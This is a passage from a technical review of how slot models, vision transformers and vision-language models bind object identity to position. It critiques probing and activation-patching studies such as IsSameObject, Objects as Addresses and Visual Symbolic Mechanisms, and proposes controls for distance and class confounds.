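In all the designs so far, a slot can in principle take an object from anywhere in the image. *SPACE* (Lin, Wu et al., 2020) instead divides the image into a grid and lets each cell represent at most one nearby object. Each cell has separate variables for whether it has an object and for the object's location and size, its depth in the scene, and its appearance. The location is relative to the cell, so finding the object's position in the image requires knowing which cell it belongs to.

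The model uses "where" to cut a box out of the image and computes "what" from this cutout. Two identical cars produce nearly the same cutout wherever they are, apart from any surroundings inside the box, so "what" can encode little about absolute position. To decode, the model draws the object from "what" and pastes it into the image at the place given by "where".

SPACE therefore ties slots to locations more closely than Slot Attention does, yet separates position from appearance more cleanly. However, its grid can split a large object across several cells, so Lin and colleagues sometimes add a penalty to prevent this.

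Biza and colleagues report a foreground ARI of 17.5 for SPACE on CLEVRTex, far below Slot Attention's 54.5. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the grid. Lin and colleagues note that box-based methods have trouble with complex shapes, which is why SPACE represents the background separately.

### Learned queries in a detector

A weaker tie between slots and places can develop during training. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) describes DETR, a detector that learns from labelled photographs to predict a box and a category for every object. DETR has 100 vectors called object queries, which are the same for every image. A transformer turns each query into an output vector using attention to the image and the other queries, and a small network predicts a box and a category from each output vector. During training, an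 algorithm matches every true object to exactly one prediction.

Carion and colleagues ran DETR on the validation images of COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs, and plotted the boxes predicted by 20 of its queries. Each query had learned to specialise in certain areas and box sizes, but none was confined to a single region. Almost all sometimes predicted a box covering most of the image, and objects of that size are common in COCO.

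They found no comparable specialisation by category. No training image contained more than 13 giraffes, but when they made an image with 24, DETR detected them all. At least 24 of the 100 queries can therefore detect a giraffe, so the model doesn't reserve just one or two queries for giraffes. However, this one image doesn't rule out weaker preferences among the other queries.

The object queries thus encode something about position before the model has seen the image. Carion and colleagues describe them as "learnt positional encodings", but the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) calls them "learned queries, not positional embeddings". The plot of predicted boxes is better evidence than either label, and it suggests a loose preference for certain places and sizes. The output vectors, by contrast, must each contain their object's actual position and category, because the same network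 processes them all, one at a time.

In DETR's ablation, removing the position encodings of the image features lowered average precision, a score for correct categories and well-placed boxes, from 39.2 to 32.8. Both versions supplied the object queries only once, at the start. The model still found many objects, possibly because its convolutional network provided some position information. Removing the encodings only from the part of the transformer that processes the image left average precision just 1.3 points below the best version.

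Later detectors separate position from content more explicitly. *DAB-DETR* (2022) splits each query into a box and a content vector, and updates both at each layer to fit the box to the object. *Conditional DETR V2* (2022) predicts the first boxes from the image, so the starting positions can vary between images.

Slot Attention in its original form can't develop DETR's kind of specialisation, because it draws the starting values of all its slots from the same distribution. A slot's random starting value can bias it towards one side of the image, but that bias doesn't carry over to the next draw.

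Locatello and colleagues also trained a version with a separate starting distribution for each slot. It did slightly better on the supervised task and worse on the unsupervised one, and it can't use extra slots after training. Many newer models, including Invariant Slot Attention and BO-QSA, nevertheless learn their starting values. Researchers would need to plot where each slot's objects lie across many images, as Carion and colleagues did for DETR, before treating such a model's slots as exchangeable.

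## Whether vision transformers without slots mark objects or nearby patches

A vision transformer has no slots, so nothing in its design gathers an object's patches into one vector. If it groups patches by object, the grouping has to lie in relations between patch tokens. Li and colleagues trained probes on pairs of tokens to decode one such relation, IsSameObject, which holds when two patches lie on the same object. Whether the tokens encode this relation also matters for slot models, because many of them build their slots from these tokens.

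A probe could also score high just by picking out nearby patches, because two patches on the same object are usually close together.

### The IsSameObject probe and its rivals

The main probe takes two tokens *x* and *y* from the same layer and computes

IsSameObject(*x*, *y*) = σ(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The matrix *W*₁ turns a token into a much shorter list of numbers, and *W*₂ does the same but flips the sign of some of them. The probe multiplies the two tokens' lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Li and colleagues call it quadratic because every term multiplies a number from one token by a number from the other. They expected the probe to work because attention scores have the same form.

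In tests on DINOv2-Large, which has 24 layers, the quadratic probe was more accurate than four other probes from the middle layers onward. The tests used ADE20K, a set of photographs with labelled objects. What this result shows depends on which of the four the quadratic probe is compared with.

The linear probe adds up a score for each token, σ(*w* · *x* + *w* · *y* + *b*), so it can't express whether two patches belong to the same object, whatever the tokens contain. Before the sigmoid, a patch from object A paired with one from object B scores *w* · *A* + *w* · *B* + *b*, which is exactly halfway between the scores for two A patches and two B patches. The probe therefore can't score both same-object pairs above the mixed pair. It can still beat guessing, for instance by learning that two patches of sky usually belong together. Because the the probe is limited by its additive form, its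 poor result is little evidence about the transformer.

The diagonal probe, which multiplies each entry of *x* only by the same entry of *y*, did worse than the full version. The signal is therefore spread over combinations of entries, as position can be in the slot (*a* + *p*, *a* − *p*).

The class probe predicts a category for each of two patches and checks whether the predictions agree. If the patches come from two different cars, both predictions are "car", so the probe wrongly scores them as the same object. Because the quadratic probe does better, Li and colleagues conclude that the tokens hold finer information than class, enough to distinguish two identical cars. But a probe that combined class with nearness would also beat the class probe.

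The last alternative probe assigns each patch to one of a few numbered objects, then compares the numbers. It also did worse, but this is only weak evidence that the transformer stores no such numbers. The probe is hard to train because "object 3" has no fixed meaning from one image to the next.

None of these comparisons rules out nearness, because the quadratic form can compute it. Suppose each token contains the list (1, *p*, *p*²), where *p* is the patch's coordinate, and the other token contains (1, *q*, *q*²). A suitable matrix gives

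2*pq* − *p*² − *q*² = −(*p* − *q*)²

This score is highest for patches at the same place and falls as they move apart. It uses no information about objects.

### How high the scores are

Most patch pairs in the test come from different objects, so always answering "different" gives a baseline accuracy of 72.6%. The table gives each model's best layer. CLIP learns to match images with captions, the supervised model learns to classify images, and MAE (masked autoencoder) learns to fill in hidden patches. Depth runs from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last, and the final column gives the share of the baseline's errors that the probe avoids.

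| Model | Depth of best layer | Accuracy (%) | Baseline errors avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2 | 64 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8 | 59 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5 | 54 |
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7 | 51 |
| Supervised, Large | 0.39 | 84.2 | 42 |
| CLIP, Large | 0.65 | 82.9 | 38 |
| MAE, Large | 0.13 | 76.3 | 14 |

Li and colleagues take the low MAE score as a sign that models acquire binding through particular training objectives rather than as a by-product of their architecture.

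They also report a "distance-based" baseline of 77.16%. It puts a threshold on the distance between two token vectors, so it measures how similar the tokens are, not how far apart the patches are in the image. Their other baselines use token similarity or attention scores. They don't report a baseline that puts a threshold on distance in the image, which would matter most here.

Nearness could explain much of why vision transformers without slots appear to mark objects. *Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau, Saunier and Bouachir, 2026) compares two pairs of patches in COCO photographs, one from the same object and one from two objects of the same category. The same-object pair is the closer pair 79% of the time, so distance alone can usually identify it without a vision model.

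### Two identical cars

To test whether the transformer distinguishes similar-looking objects, Li and colleagues applied their trained probe to a constructed image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another brand, and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers, it linked patches of the same individual object. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together as one object.

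A simpler image, with two identical cars and a boat, showed the same result in more detail. Before layer 12, pairs with one patch on each car correctly scored close to 0. Their scores then rose gradually, and many were close to 1 by the final layer. Scores for pairs within one object rose over the same layers, from around 0.5 towards 1. So the probe separated the cars in the early layers partly because it linked few patches of any kind there.

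Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each patch's coordinates, and the error rose markedly at layer 21. They interpret this to mean that the network first uses position to support binding, since identical patches differ only in position at the input, and later discards it to make room for information about what objects are.

The symmetry proof supports the first half of this claim, at least for exact copies, but the second half is much less certain. Li and colleagues call the experiment a toy, and it rests on a few constructed images. The probe was trained on ordinary photographs, which rarely contain exact duplicates, so its scores on duplicates might reflect how it generalises as much as what the tokens contain. The timing doesn't quite fit either, because the cars seem to start merging well before the coordinate error jumps at layer 21. A third change, such as tokens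 taking on more information about category, could also cause both.

A related experiment used four identical cars, each cut into patches along the same grid. Li and colleagues subtracted the token of each patch on car A from the token of the matching patch on cars B, C and D. The differences formed three distinct clusters, one for each car, which they interpret as object-level representations. But tokens that stored only position would produce the same clusters. If car A covers columns 2 to 5 and car B covers columns 12 to 15, every patch on B is 10 columns from its match on A. A token that stored only the column would give a difference of 10 for every pair from A and B, and some other constant for C and for D. Li and colleagues count any difference due to position as part of the token's "binding" component, so this experiment doesn't show whether the tokens mark objects or only locations.

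### How much position the later layers lose

Two other groups measured position in DINOv2, and their results seem to disagree. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained linear decoders to predict a token's exact position on a grid of 256 patches in the 12-layer DINOv2-Base. Accuracy was almost perfect in early layers and stayed high until layer 8, then dropped sharply. The number of dimensions that encode position also fell, from many to about two.

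Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, instead predicted each patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates as continuous values. They used microscope images of materials, which look much the same everywhere, so that a probe couldn't infer a patch's height from cues such as sky. The probe explained 76% of the variance using the output of DINOv2-Base, 86% using DINOv2-Small and 97% using DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Within DINOv2, the figure stayed fairly constant across layers.

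Both results can be true. With patches spread evenly over the image, an explained variance of 76% means a typical error of about 14% of the image width. On a grid 16 patches wide, that is more than two patches, so a decoder trying to predict the exact patch will usually fail. But the error is easily small enough to tell a car on the left from a car on the right. The later layers lose precise position but keep rough position, and the remnant is two-dimensional, as a rough pair of coordinates would need.

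This weakens the idea that the network merges the cars because it has lost their positions. However, microscope images are very different from the images these models trained on, and Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that position stands out more in unfamiliar images. On photographs of textures, explained variance for DINOv2-Base was only 57%, which corresponds to an error of about 19% of the image width.

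The same measurements suggest that IsSameObject accuracy doesn't depend only on how much position information a model keeps. At the output, CLIP scored 12% and a supervised transformer 7% on the microscope images, yet both did fairly well on IsSameObject. MAE scored 79% but did badly on IsSameObject. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues used larger versions of these models and took each one's best layer, which for CLIP and the supervised model comes well before the output.

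Pawlowsky and colleagues also removed most of the position information from DINOv2-Small by changing how it receives position and training it further. The explained variance on microscope images fell from 86% to below zero, but the model labelled the categories in ordinary photographs about as well as before. Kind identity therefore needs little absolute position information here, which agrees with what Locatello and colleagues found when they trained Slot Attention without position embeddings. The model can label both cars "car" without telling them apart, so the result doesn't show whether instance identity needs absolute position information.

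### Shuffling the binding component

To test whether anything depends on the relation the probe detects, Li and colleagues changed the tokens at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where the probe works best. They treated each token as the sum of a feature part and a binding part, and used the probe's matrix to pick out the binding part.

One experiment shuffled the binding parts among the patches of an image. Another used the true object masks to move each patch's binding part towards the average for its object. Both experiments then trained new linear readouts to segment the image, either by category (semantic) or by individual object (instance), and scored the overlap with the true masks. The shuffling experiment also measured the DINO loss, which is part of the model's original training objective (lower is better).

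| Change at layer 18 | Semantic overlap (%) | Instance overlap (%) | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half the binding parts shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Halfway to the object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | – |

Shuffling reduced the instance score by a fifth and the semantic score by a ninth. The information the probe finds is therefore useful for segmentation, and somewhat more useful for separating individuals than for naming categories. The higher loss also suggests that the model's later layers use this information. Still, shuffling any large part of the tokens would probably do some harm, so a fair comparison would shuffle a different part of the same size.

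The object averages are computed from the true masks, so they already contain part of the answer the readout must predict. Even with that help, the instance score rises by less than two points.

Neither experiment distinguishes an object mark from a position. If the binding part contained only coordinates, shuffling it would give patches the wrong coordinates and make instances harder to separate. Replacing it with the object's average would give every patch of a car the coordinates of the car's centre, which would help separate that car from the next one. These results would match the pattern in the table. Shuffling binding parts only among patches of the same object would help distinguish the two explanations. This scrambles position within the object but keeps any mark its patches share, so instance segmentation should hardly suffer if it relies on that mark.

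Li and colleagues state that they have not shown that binding affects performance on later tasks, and that they assume a token splits cleanly into two parts. They also found that attention weights in the middle layers correlate with IsSameObject scores, but the correlations, 0.16 and 0.20, account for only 3% to 4% of the variation in attention.

### Binding weakens with distance

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint, examined how the probe's score depends on distance in the image. Singal trained IsSameObject probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then looked only at same-object pairs. A probe that responded purely to objecthood would link two patches of a bus equally well at any distance. The actual scores fell with distance *d* roughly as

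*P*(same | *d*) = *a* exp(−*d*/*λ*) + *c*

Here *a* is the size of the part that fades, *λ* sets how quickly it fades, and *c* is a floor. On COCO, with DINOv3-Large, *λ* was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43, so the fading part halves every 3.8 patches.

Object size could distort this measurement. Only large objects contain widely separated patches, so if the probe did badly on large objects for some other reason, distance would wrongly appear to be the cause. Singal therefore sorted objects into size bands and measured the effect of distance within each. These are the scores for layer 6 of DINOv3-Large on ADE20K, with sizes and distances in patches.

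| Distance apart | Object size 8–16 | Size 16–32 | Size 32–64 | Size 64+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Up to about 10 patches apart, the columns are almost identical, so the score depends on distance and hardly on object size. The bottom two rows are less reliable. Singal notes that the farthest bins hold few pairs, and an object of at most 16 patches can contain two patches 15 apart only if it is very thin or in pieces. For the largest objects, the score is still falling at the end of the table, so it may not have levelled off.

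The decline might also have come from the form of the probe, so Singal tried three. The first was the quadratic probe. The second, which Singal calls linear, takes a weighted sum of the products of matching entries, which makes it the same as Li and colleagues' diagonal probe. The third was a small neural network that received those products and the absolute differences between entries. All three showed the decline in both DINOv2 and DINOv3, but its size varied a lot. In DINOv3, the drop from near pairs (under 4 patches) to far pairs (over 15) was 0.19 with the quadratic probe, 0.33 with the diagonal probe and 0.44 with the neural network. The decline is therefore well supported, but any length scale measured for it depends partly on the probe. CLIP also showed the decline, with *λ* at about 7.6.

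### What the floor means

Singal gives the floor *c* more weight than the decline. A decline is expected because nearby patches look alike, but Singal argues that proximity can't explain why distant patches of the same object still score well above zero.

That argument also depends on the score for *different*-object pairs at the same distance, which the curve doesn't show. If two patches 20 apart score 0.5 when they share an object and 0.2 when they don't, the probe still detects whether they share an object at that distance, but if both kinds of pair score 0.5, it doesn't.

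A probe that had no information except distance could even produce the whole curve. Imagine a training set with 1,000 pairs of each kind:

| Distance | Same-object pairs | Different-object pairs | Best guess from distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 600 | 200 | 600/800 = 0.75 |
| Far | 400 | 800 | 400/1,200 = 0.33 |

The best such probe would give every near pair 0.75 and every far pair 0.33. If only same-object pairs were plotted, its scores would fall with distance and level off well above zero, at a value reflecting how often far pairs in the training set share an object. Singal could settle the matter by plotting both kinds of pair, or by reporting how well the probe separates them within each distance bin.

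The real probes do respond to something besides distance, and Singal's evidence on class shows this better than the floor does. When two patches came from different objects, the probe correctly rejected the pair less often if the objects were of the same class, such as two cars, than if they were of different classes, such as a car and a boat. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. Matching the pairs for distance left a gap of 12.6 points and matching them for object size left 13.1, so neither explains it.

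For comparison, Singal classified pairs by token similarity alone. The gap was then 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, and Singal concludes that the trained probe detects more than similar features. This is plausible, but the raw gaps aren't quite comparable, because a weak classifier tends to have a small gap, and one that guessed at random would have none. Comparing two classifiers with the same overall accuracy would be more convincing.

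Singal also suggests that the floor and the class gap reflect one underlying component, because they tend to rise and fall together across layers. The evidence is weak, as Singal acknowledges, because it comes from only four layers per model. In DINOv2, the floor was about 0.5 in the first half of the network and close to zero at the output.

The class gaps at those four layers suggest that the constructed image of identical red cars doesn't represent what happens in typical photographs. In DINOv2 the gap was 6.7 points about a quarter of the way through the network, 13.5 halfway, 6.8 at three-quarters, and 4.0 at the output. If later layers generally merged objects of the same class, as they did with the red cars, the gap should be largest near the end, but it is smallest there. Ordinary same-class objects differ in colour, angle and lighting, which may keep them apart where exact copies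 merge.

Together, the two studies support the claim that a trained probe can use DINOv2 and CLIP tokens to judge whether two patches belong together, and that its judgement depends on both how close the patches are and whether they share a class. Neither study shows how much instance identity contributes when distance and class are held constant. Singal compares pairs of patches from different objects of the same class with pairs from objects of different classes. To isolate instance identity, the same-class pairs would have to be compared with pairs from a single object at the same distance.

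### Holding distance and class constant

*Objects as Addresses* compares pairs of patches on objects of one category. For each same-object pair with a given offset, such as three patches across and one down, the test includes a pair from two different objects with exactly that offset. Neither class nor distance can then show whether two patches share an object, and the score from nearness alone falls from 79% to chance.

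Sabri and his co-authors compared tokens or used quantities that the transformer already computes, without training a probe. In each attention head, every patch has a query, a key and a value. The researchers chose the best layer and head on 102 images, and the scores below are for 101 held-out photographs. Each score is the probability that a same-object pair outranks a different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance.

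| Model | Token similarity | Value similarity | Attention between the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| DINOv3 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| MAE | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Supervised | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Some instance information therefore remains under the strictest control, but it barely affects the tokens' overall similarity. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' findings. Queries and keys are linear functions of the tokens, so the tokens must contain whatever information the attention scores use, and an attention score has the same form as the quadratic probe. But the 90% accuracy is weak evidence of instance identity, because most of the pairs used to measure it could probably be separated by class or distance.

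The good result for MAE is surprising because it scored only 76.3% in Li and colleagues' test. Singal's probe also did poorly on MAE, separating the two kinds of pair only 54% of the time. A probe that used only nearness should score higher than that, and Pawlowsky and colleagues could decode coordinates from MAE's tokens quite well. The probes apparently failed to extract information that was there, so their low scores don't establish that MAE lacks binding.

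Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) found similar evidence in *I Walk the Line*. They trained the quadratic probe on images of two identical coloured blobs, placed only 5 to 12 pixels apart to make nearness a less useful cue. The probe reached 99.0% accuracy on MAE and 98.7% on DINOv2, compared with 50.1% for always guessing the more common answer.

They then broke up the outlines, either by rotating each patch or by shuffling the patches among the places each blob occupied. On the easier of these two controls, accuracy was still 87.3% for MAE and 87.2% for DINOv2. The blobs are identical, so the remaining accuracy presumably comes mostly from location rather than appearance. Intact outlines raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points across seven models and two kinds of shape. Some of the binding signal therefore depends on whether an edge continues from one patch to the next, a cue distinct from both distance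 and class. Tartaglini and Lepori traced part of this signal to particular attention heads, mostly in the first four layers. Disabling five of these heads often reduced the probe's accuracy more for intact shapes than for broken ones, a result they call somewhat preliminary.

### An object's mark can be a place

In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and his co-authors used attention heads to give each patch an "attention address", which is the average of the positions its attention goes to, weighted by how much attention each receives. Patches on one object tend to share an address, even when they look different. When the patches came from different body parts of people in the same photograph, addresses separated the individuals with a score of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for token similarity.

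Exact copies of an object get different addresses. When the experimenters pasted identical zebras onto a background and moved one of them, its address in layer 10 of 12 changed with its position, while the other's barely changed. This held in both DINOv2 and DINOv3. The result may be compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that identical objects merge near the top of the network, because layer 10 of 12 corresponds to about layer 20 of 24, just before their probe's coordinate error jumped. Layer 10 comes after the point where Fel and colleagues could no longer decode exact position from DINOv2-Base, so rough position seems to be enough to give copies different addresses.

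To find out how a head picks an address, the paper's authors averaged the keys at each grid position over many images. A simple function of row *r* and column *c* described 91% of how this average key varies across the grid in DINOv2. Each query then assigns every location a score of the form

*F*(*r*, *c*) = *αr* + *βc* + *γr*² + *δc*² + *εrc*

where the query determines the five coefficients. The two linear terms favour one side of the image, and the others can create a peak in the middle of it. The location favoured by this score accounted for 62% of the variation in the actual addresses.

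An intervention supports the account. The experimenters replaced the five coefficients in the query of a patch on person A with those from a patch on person B, without changing the image. The head's attention moved from A to B. Changing the query by the same amount in other directions left attention mostly on A. Heads in later layers still attended more to A, however, so the edit redirects one head's attention without changing which person the patch belongs to for the network as a whole.

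In these heads, the mark that identifies an individual object is also spatial. The patches of one zebra share a mark that reflects the zebra's location rather than each patch's own. A zebra's head and hind leg share this mark, but two patches equally far apart on different zebras do not. The mark doesn't include the animal's category. The values in the same heads carried category better but distinguished individuals less well.

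Sabri and his co-authors grouped patches by their five coefficients in 1,587 COCO photographs with repeated objects and got an ARI of 0.615, scored on the foreground only. Clustering DINOv2's final tokens the same way gave 0.289, and the slot model SPOT reached 0.356. A slot model that receives only the final tokens starts from features in which repeated objects tend to merge, even though heads a few layers earlier separated them.

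## How vision-language models use position to retrieve an object's features

A vision-language model answers questions about images. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into patch tokens, and a small network converts these into vectors that a language model can process alongside the words of the question. The model has no slots, but to answer "What colour is the square?", it still has to pick out the square and report its colour.

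This makes such models useful for testing whether they use location as the pointer to an object. The answer shows which object the model picked, so researchers can edit its internal vectors and see whether it picks a different one. *Objects as Addresses* used a similar edit to shift one attention head's focus from one person to another in DINOv2, but DINOv2 doesn't produce answers, so the paper couldn't test whether the edit changed one.

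### Binding IDs in language models

The idea of an internal pointer comes from work on text. Suppose a language model reads that Ana lives in Peru and Ben lives in Chad, and must then say where Ben lives. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add matching marks to the vectors of a name and its country. They call such a pair of marks a binding ID. For pair *k*,

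name vector ≈ content of the name + *e*ₖ

country vector ≈ content of the country + *a*ₖ

The marks don't depend on which name or country they accompany, and researchers can edit the marks to make the model pair names with the wrong countries.

Randomly chosen vectors fail as binding IDs, but points between or beyond two valid binding IDs often work. The model confuses binding IDs that are close together but reliably distinguishes those that are far apart. Binding IDs therefore behave more like locations in an abstract space than like arbitrary labels such as A and B.

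### Position first, features later

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) looked for a counterpart in Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model whose language part has 28 layers. They concluded that the model retrieves an object's features using position IDs, which are internal vectors that mark the object's location.

In their main task, the model sees six coloured shapes in a grid and a caption that describes five of them, and has to complete the caption with the sixth. The researchers examined the vector of the caption's last token, because the model predicts the next word from it. The caption doesn't mention the sixth object, so the model can't copy that object's colour or shape from the text into this vector.

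They compared these vectors across many images using representational similarity analysis. This method measures how similar the model's vectors are for each pair of images, then correlates those similarities with the ones expected if the vectors encoded only position or only features. For example, if the missing object is a red square at the upper left in one image and a red circle at the upper left in another, the expected similarity is 1 for position and ½ for features, since the colours match but the shapes don't.

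Position similarity peaked at layer 19, and feature similarity peaked in later layers. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed the same order, with the vectors separating by the missing object's position around layers 19 and 20, and by its colour and shape around layers 23 to 27. This suggests that the model first computes the missing object's position and then its features. But the analysis is correlational, like a probe, so it can't show that the second step depends on the first.

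### Copying one head's output into another run

Assouel and colleagues tested that with activation patching. They ran the model on one image, recorded an attention head's output at the last token, and copied it into the same head while the model processed another image. If the answer changes in the predicted way, the head's output carries the information being tested and the rest of the model uses it.

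They measured the effect with a score. Let *M*(*c*)[*w*] be the model's preference for word *w* in the original run, and *M*(*c*\*)[*w*] its preference after the copying. If *a* is the original answer and *a*\* the answer predicted after the copying, the score is

*s* = (*M*(*c*\*)[*a*\*] − *M*(*c*\*)[*a*]) − (*M*(*c*)[*a*\*] − *M*(*c*)[*a*])

Suppose the model originally gives "blue" 10 and "red" 6, and after the copying gives "blue" 7 and "red" 9. The lead of "red" over "blue" goes from −4 to 2, so the score is 6. A head that doesn't change the lead scores 0.

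Two conditions distinguish a head that carries position from one that carries features. The original image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption mentions the red square, so the correct completion starts with "blue". In the first condition, the other image shows the same two objects with their positions swapped. In the second, the red square stays in place, but a green shape replaces the blue circle.

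| Other image | If the head carries position | If the head carries features |
|---|---|---|
| Objects exchanged | Answer becomes "red" | Answer stays "blue" |
| Blue circle replaced by a green shape | Answer stays "blue" | Answer becomes "green" |

In the first row, the other image's missing object is still the blue circle, but it is on the left. A head that carries position therefore brings "left" into the original run. The red square is on the left there, so the model repeats it even though the caption has already mentioned it. If the head carried only the role of "the object not yet mentioned", the answer would not change.

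Across 50 samples per condition, the heads that passed the first test were mainly in layers 18 to 21, and those that passed the second were mainly in layers 21 to 27. Their attention patterns fit these roles. The position heads attend mostly to the caption's description of the previous object, which the model needs to avoid naming that object twice. The feature heads attend mostly to the image patches of the object the model is about to describe.

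### Swapping the keys

The most direct evidence comes from editing the image tokens. The researchers showed the model four objects in a 2 by 2 grid, each with its own shape and colour, and asked for the colour of a given shape. If the feature heads find an object by its position ID, the keys of that object's patches should contain the ID. Swapping the IDs of the object asked about and another object should then make the model report the other object's colour.

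To isolate the ID, they averaged over many images. Let *k*_A and *k*_B be the mean keys of the patches at places A and B. The average difference is

*D* = average of (*k*_B − *k*_A)

Different objects appear at each place across the images, so their shapes and colours cancel out and *D* keeps only what depends on the place. The researchers then changed the keys of all the patches on the two objects:

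*K*′_A = *K*_A + *D*,  *K*′_B = *K*_B − *D*

Suppose a key has just two entries, one for content and one for position. A square on the left has the key (0.3, −1), and a circle on the right has (0.8, 1). The average difference *D* is (0, 2), so the edit changes the keys to (0.3, 1) and (0.8, −1). A head that uses the query (0, −3) to find the left-hand object initially scores the square 3 and the circle −3, and the edit swaps these scores. If these were the only two keys, the circle's share of the attention would rise from 0.2% to 99.8%. The edit doesn't change the values, so the circle's patches still supply the circle's colour, and the model gives that colour when asked about the square.

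When applied to layers 21 to 28 of Qwen2-VL-7B, the edit produced the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of places. It was far less effective when applied before layer 21 or to all layers at once. If the feature heads had searched for "square" instead, the edit should not have changed the answer, because the square's patches keep the part of the key that describes their shape.

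The word "square" does matter earlier. Assouel and colleagues also found heads, mainly in layers 15 to 17, that match the caption's description of an object to its patches and retrieve the object's position. The model then uses this position to retrieve the object's remaining features.

A position ID determines which patches the model reads an object's features from, whereas the coordinates in a slot determine where a context-free decoder draws the object. In a still image, the position ID distinguishes one object from another (instance identity), and the patches it selects provide the information about what kind of object it is (kind identity).

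### Other models and less regular images

The first version of the study was limited to one model, simple shapes and fixed grids. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell et al., 2026), a later version, removes some of these limits. It covers seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families, and the same progression appears in all of them. In Qwen2-VL, the heads that retrieve the position of an object named in the prompt are mainly in layers 12 to 16, those that select the target's position in layers 18 and 19, and those that retrieve its features in layers 20 to 27.

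The key-swapping edit was also highly effective in the six models tested. The researchers swapped the keys before the model applied its rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position. The swapped keys therefore did not include the position signal that this step adds.

They also tested the models without a grid, on 200 computer-generated scenes in which two animals of different colours stood at varying places on a beach, in a desert or in a museum. Replacing the ID for "left" with the one for "right", or the reverse, made the models describe the other animal more than 79% of the time, whichever of the three groups of heads they edited. This figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of many settings for edit strength and number of heads. The test also covered only images with a clear left-hand and right-hand animal.

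Adding position IDs from the captioning task to the heads that select a target also improved the models' answers to questions such as "What colour is the object directly above the square?" Assouel and colleagues conclude that the models have a general-purpose index. But the experiment supplies the correct object's ID, so it shows that the later stages can use the same ID in both tasks, not that the models compute it themselves when they work out what lies above the square.

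*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) used activation patching to compare two tasks, giving an object's coordinates and answering a yes-or-no question about a spatial relation, and found that largely different attention heads drive the two. This is evidence against a single set of heads that handles location for every purpose. It doesn't refute a common index, because different heads could still use the same position information.

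### A place or a rank

A position ID might stand for fixed coordinates, such as the centre of the image, or for a place relative to the other objects. To find out, Assouel and colleagues arranged four objects in a 2 by 2 block and put the block in each corner of a 3 by 3 grid. There was always an object at the centre of the grid, but its place within the block changed. It was the lower-right object when the block was in the upper-left corner, and the upper-left object when the block was in the lower-right corner.

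In the Qwen models, the last token's vector depended much more on the object's position within the block than on its position in the image. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA models. The researchers found a similar pattern when they copied the ID of the central object from one image into the model's run on another. In the second image, one missing object shared the central object's absolute position and another shared its relative position, and the researchers checked which of the two the model named.

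But an object's relative place is hard to distinguish from its rank in reading order. In every block, the upper-left object comes first and the lower-right one last, so the ID could also mean "first" or "fourth". The first version of the study provides some support for this. When Qwen2-VL-7B listed four objects in a 2 by 2 grid without being told where to begin, it always went in reading order. It also tended to do so when the objects were irregularly placed, though less consistently. In every test, giving another object the first one's ID changed which object the model named first.

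An experiment on everyday photographs from COCO supports the same conclusion. Assouel and colleagues had no position labels for identifying the ID the model gave each object, so they used the order in which the model listed the objects. They averaged the first object's ID over many photographs and inserted this average when the model was about to name the second object in other photographs. They predicted that this would make the model repeat the first object, and it did in some cases. Because the first objects were in different places across photographs, the average should preserve their position in the list better than their precise locations, unless the model tends to start with objects in one part of the image.

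Researchers could test whether an object's ID encodes its rank in reading order or its coordinates by removing the upper-left object of a block. The upper-right object would then become first in reading order instead of second, without changing its place. If its ID changed to the one usually assigned to the first object, the ID would encode rank and contain no coordinates.

### Where the position information comes from

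In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied five models, four of which appear in neither version of the earlier study. They showed each model three squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square that lay in a given direction from another square. They then replaced the last token's whole vector with the one from a run with different colours and a different direction.

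In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying the vector from another run had no effect at any layer up to 19. Suppose the other run was about the third square, which was black there, while the third square in the current image was blue. Copying at layers 20 to 22 made the model answer "blue", so the vector carried the square's place or rank. Copying at layers 23 to 27 made it answer "black", so by then the vector carried the colour. These ranges agree closely with the layers identified earlier for position and features, and the other models and kinds of object gave consistent results.

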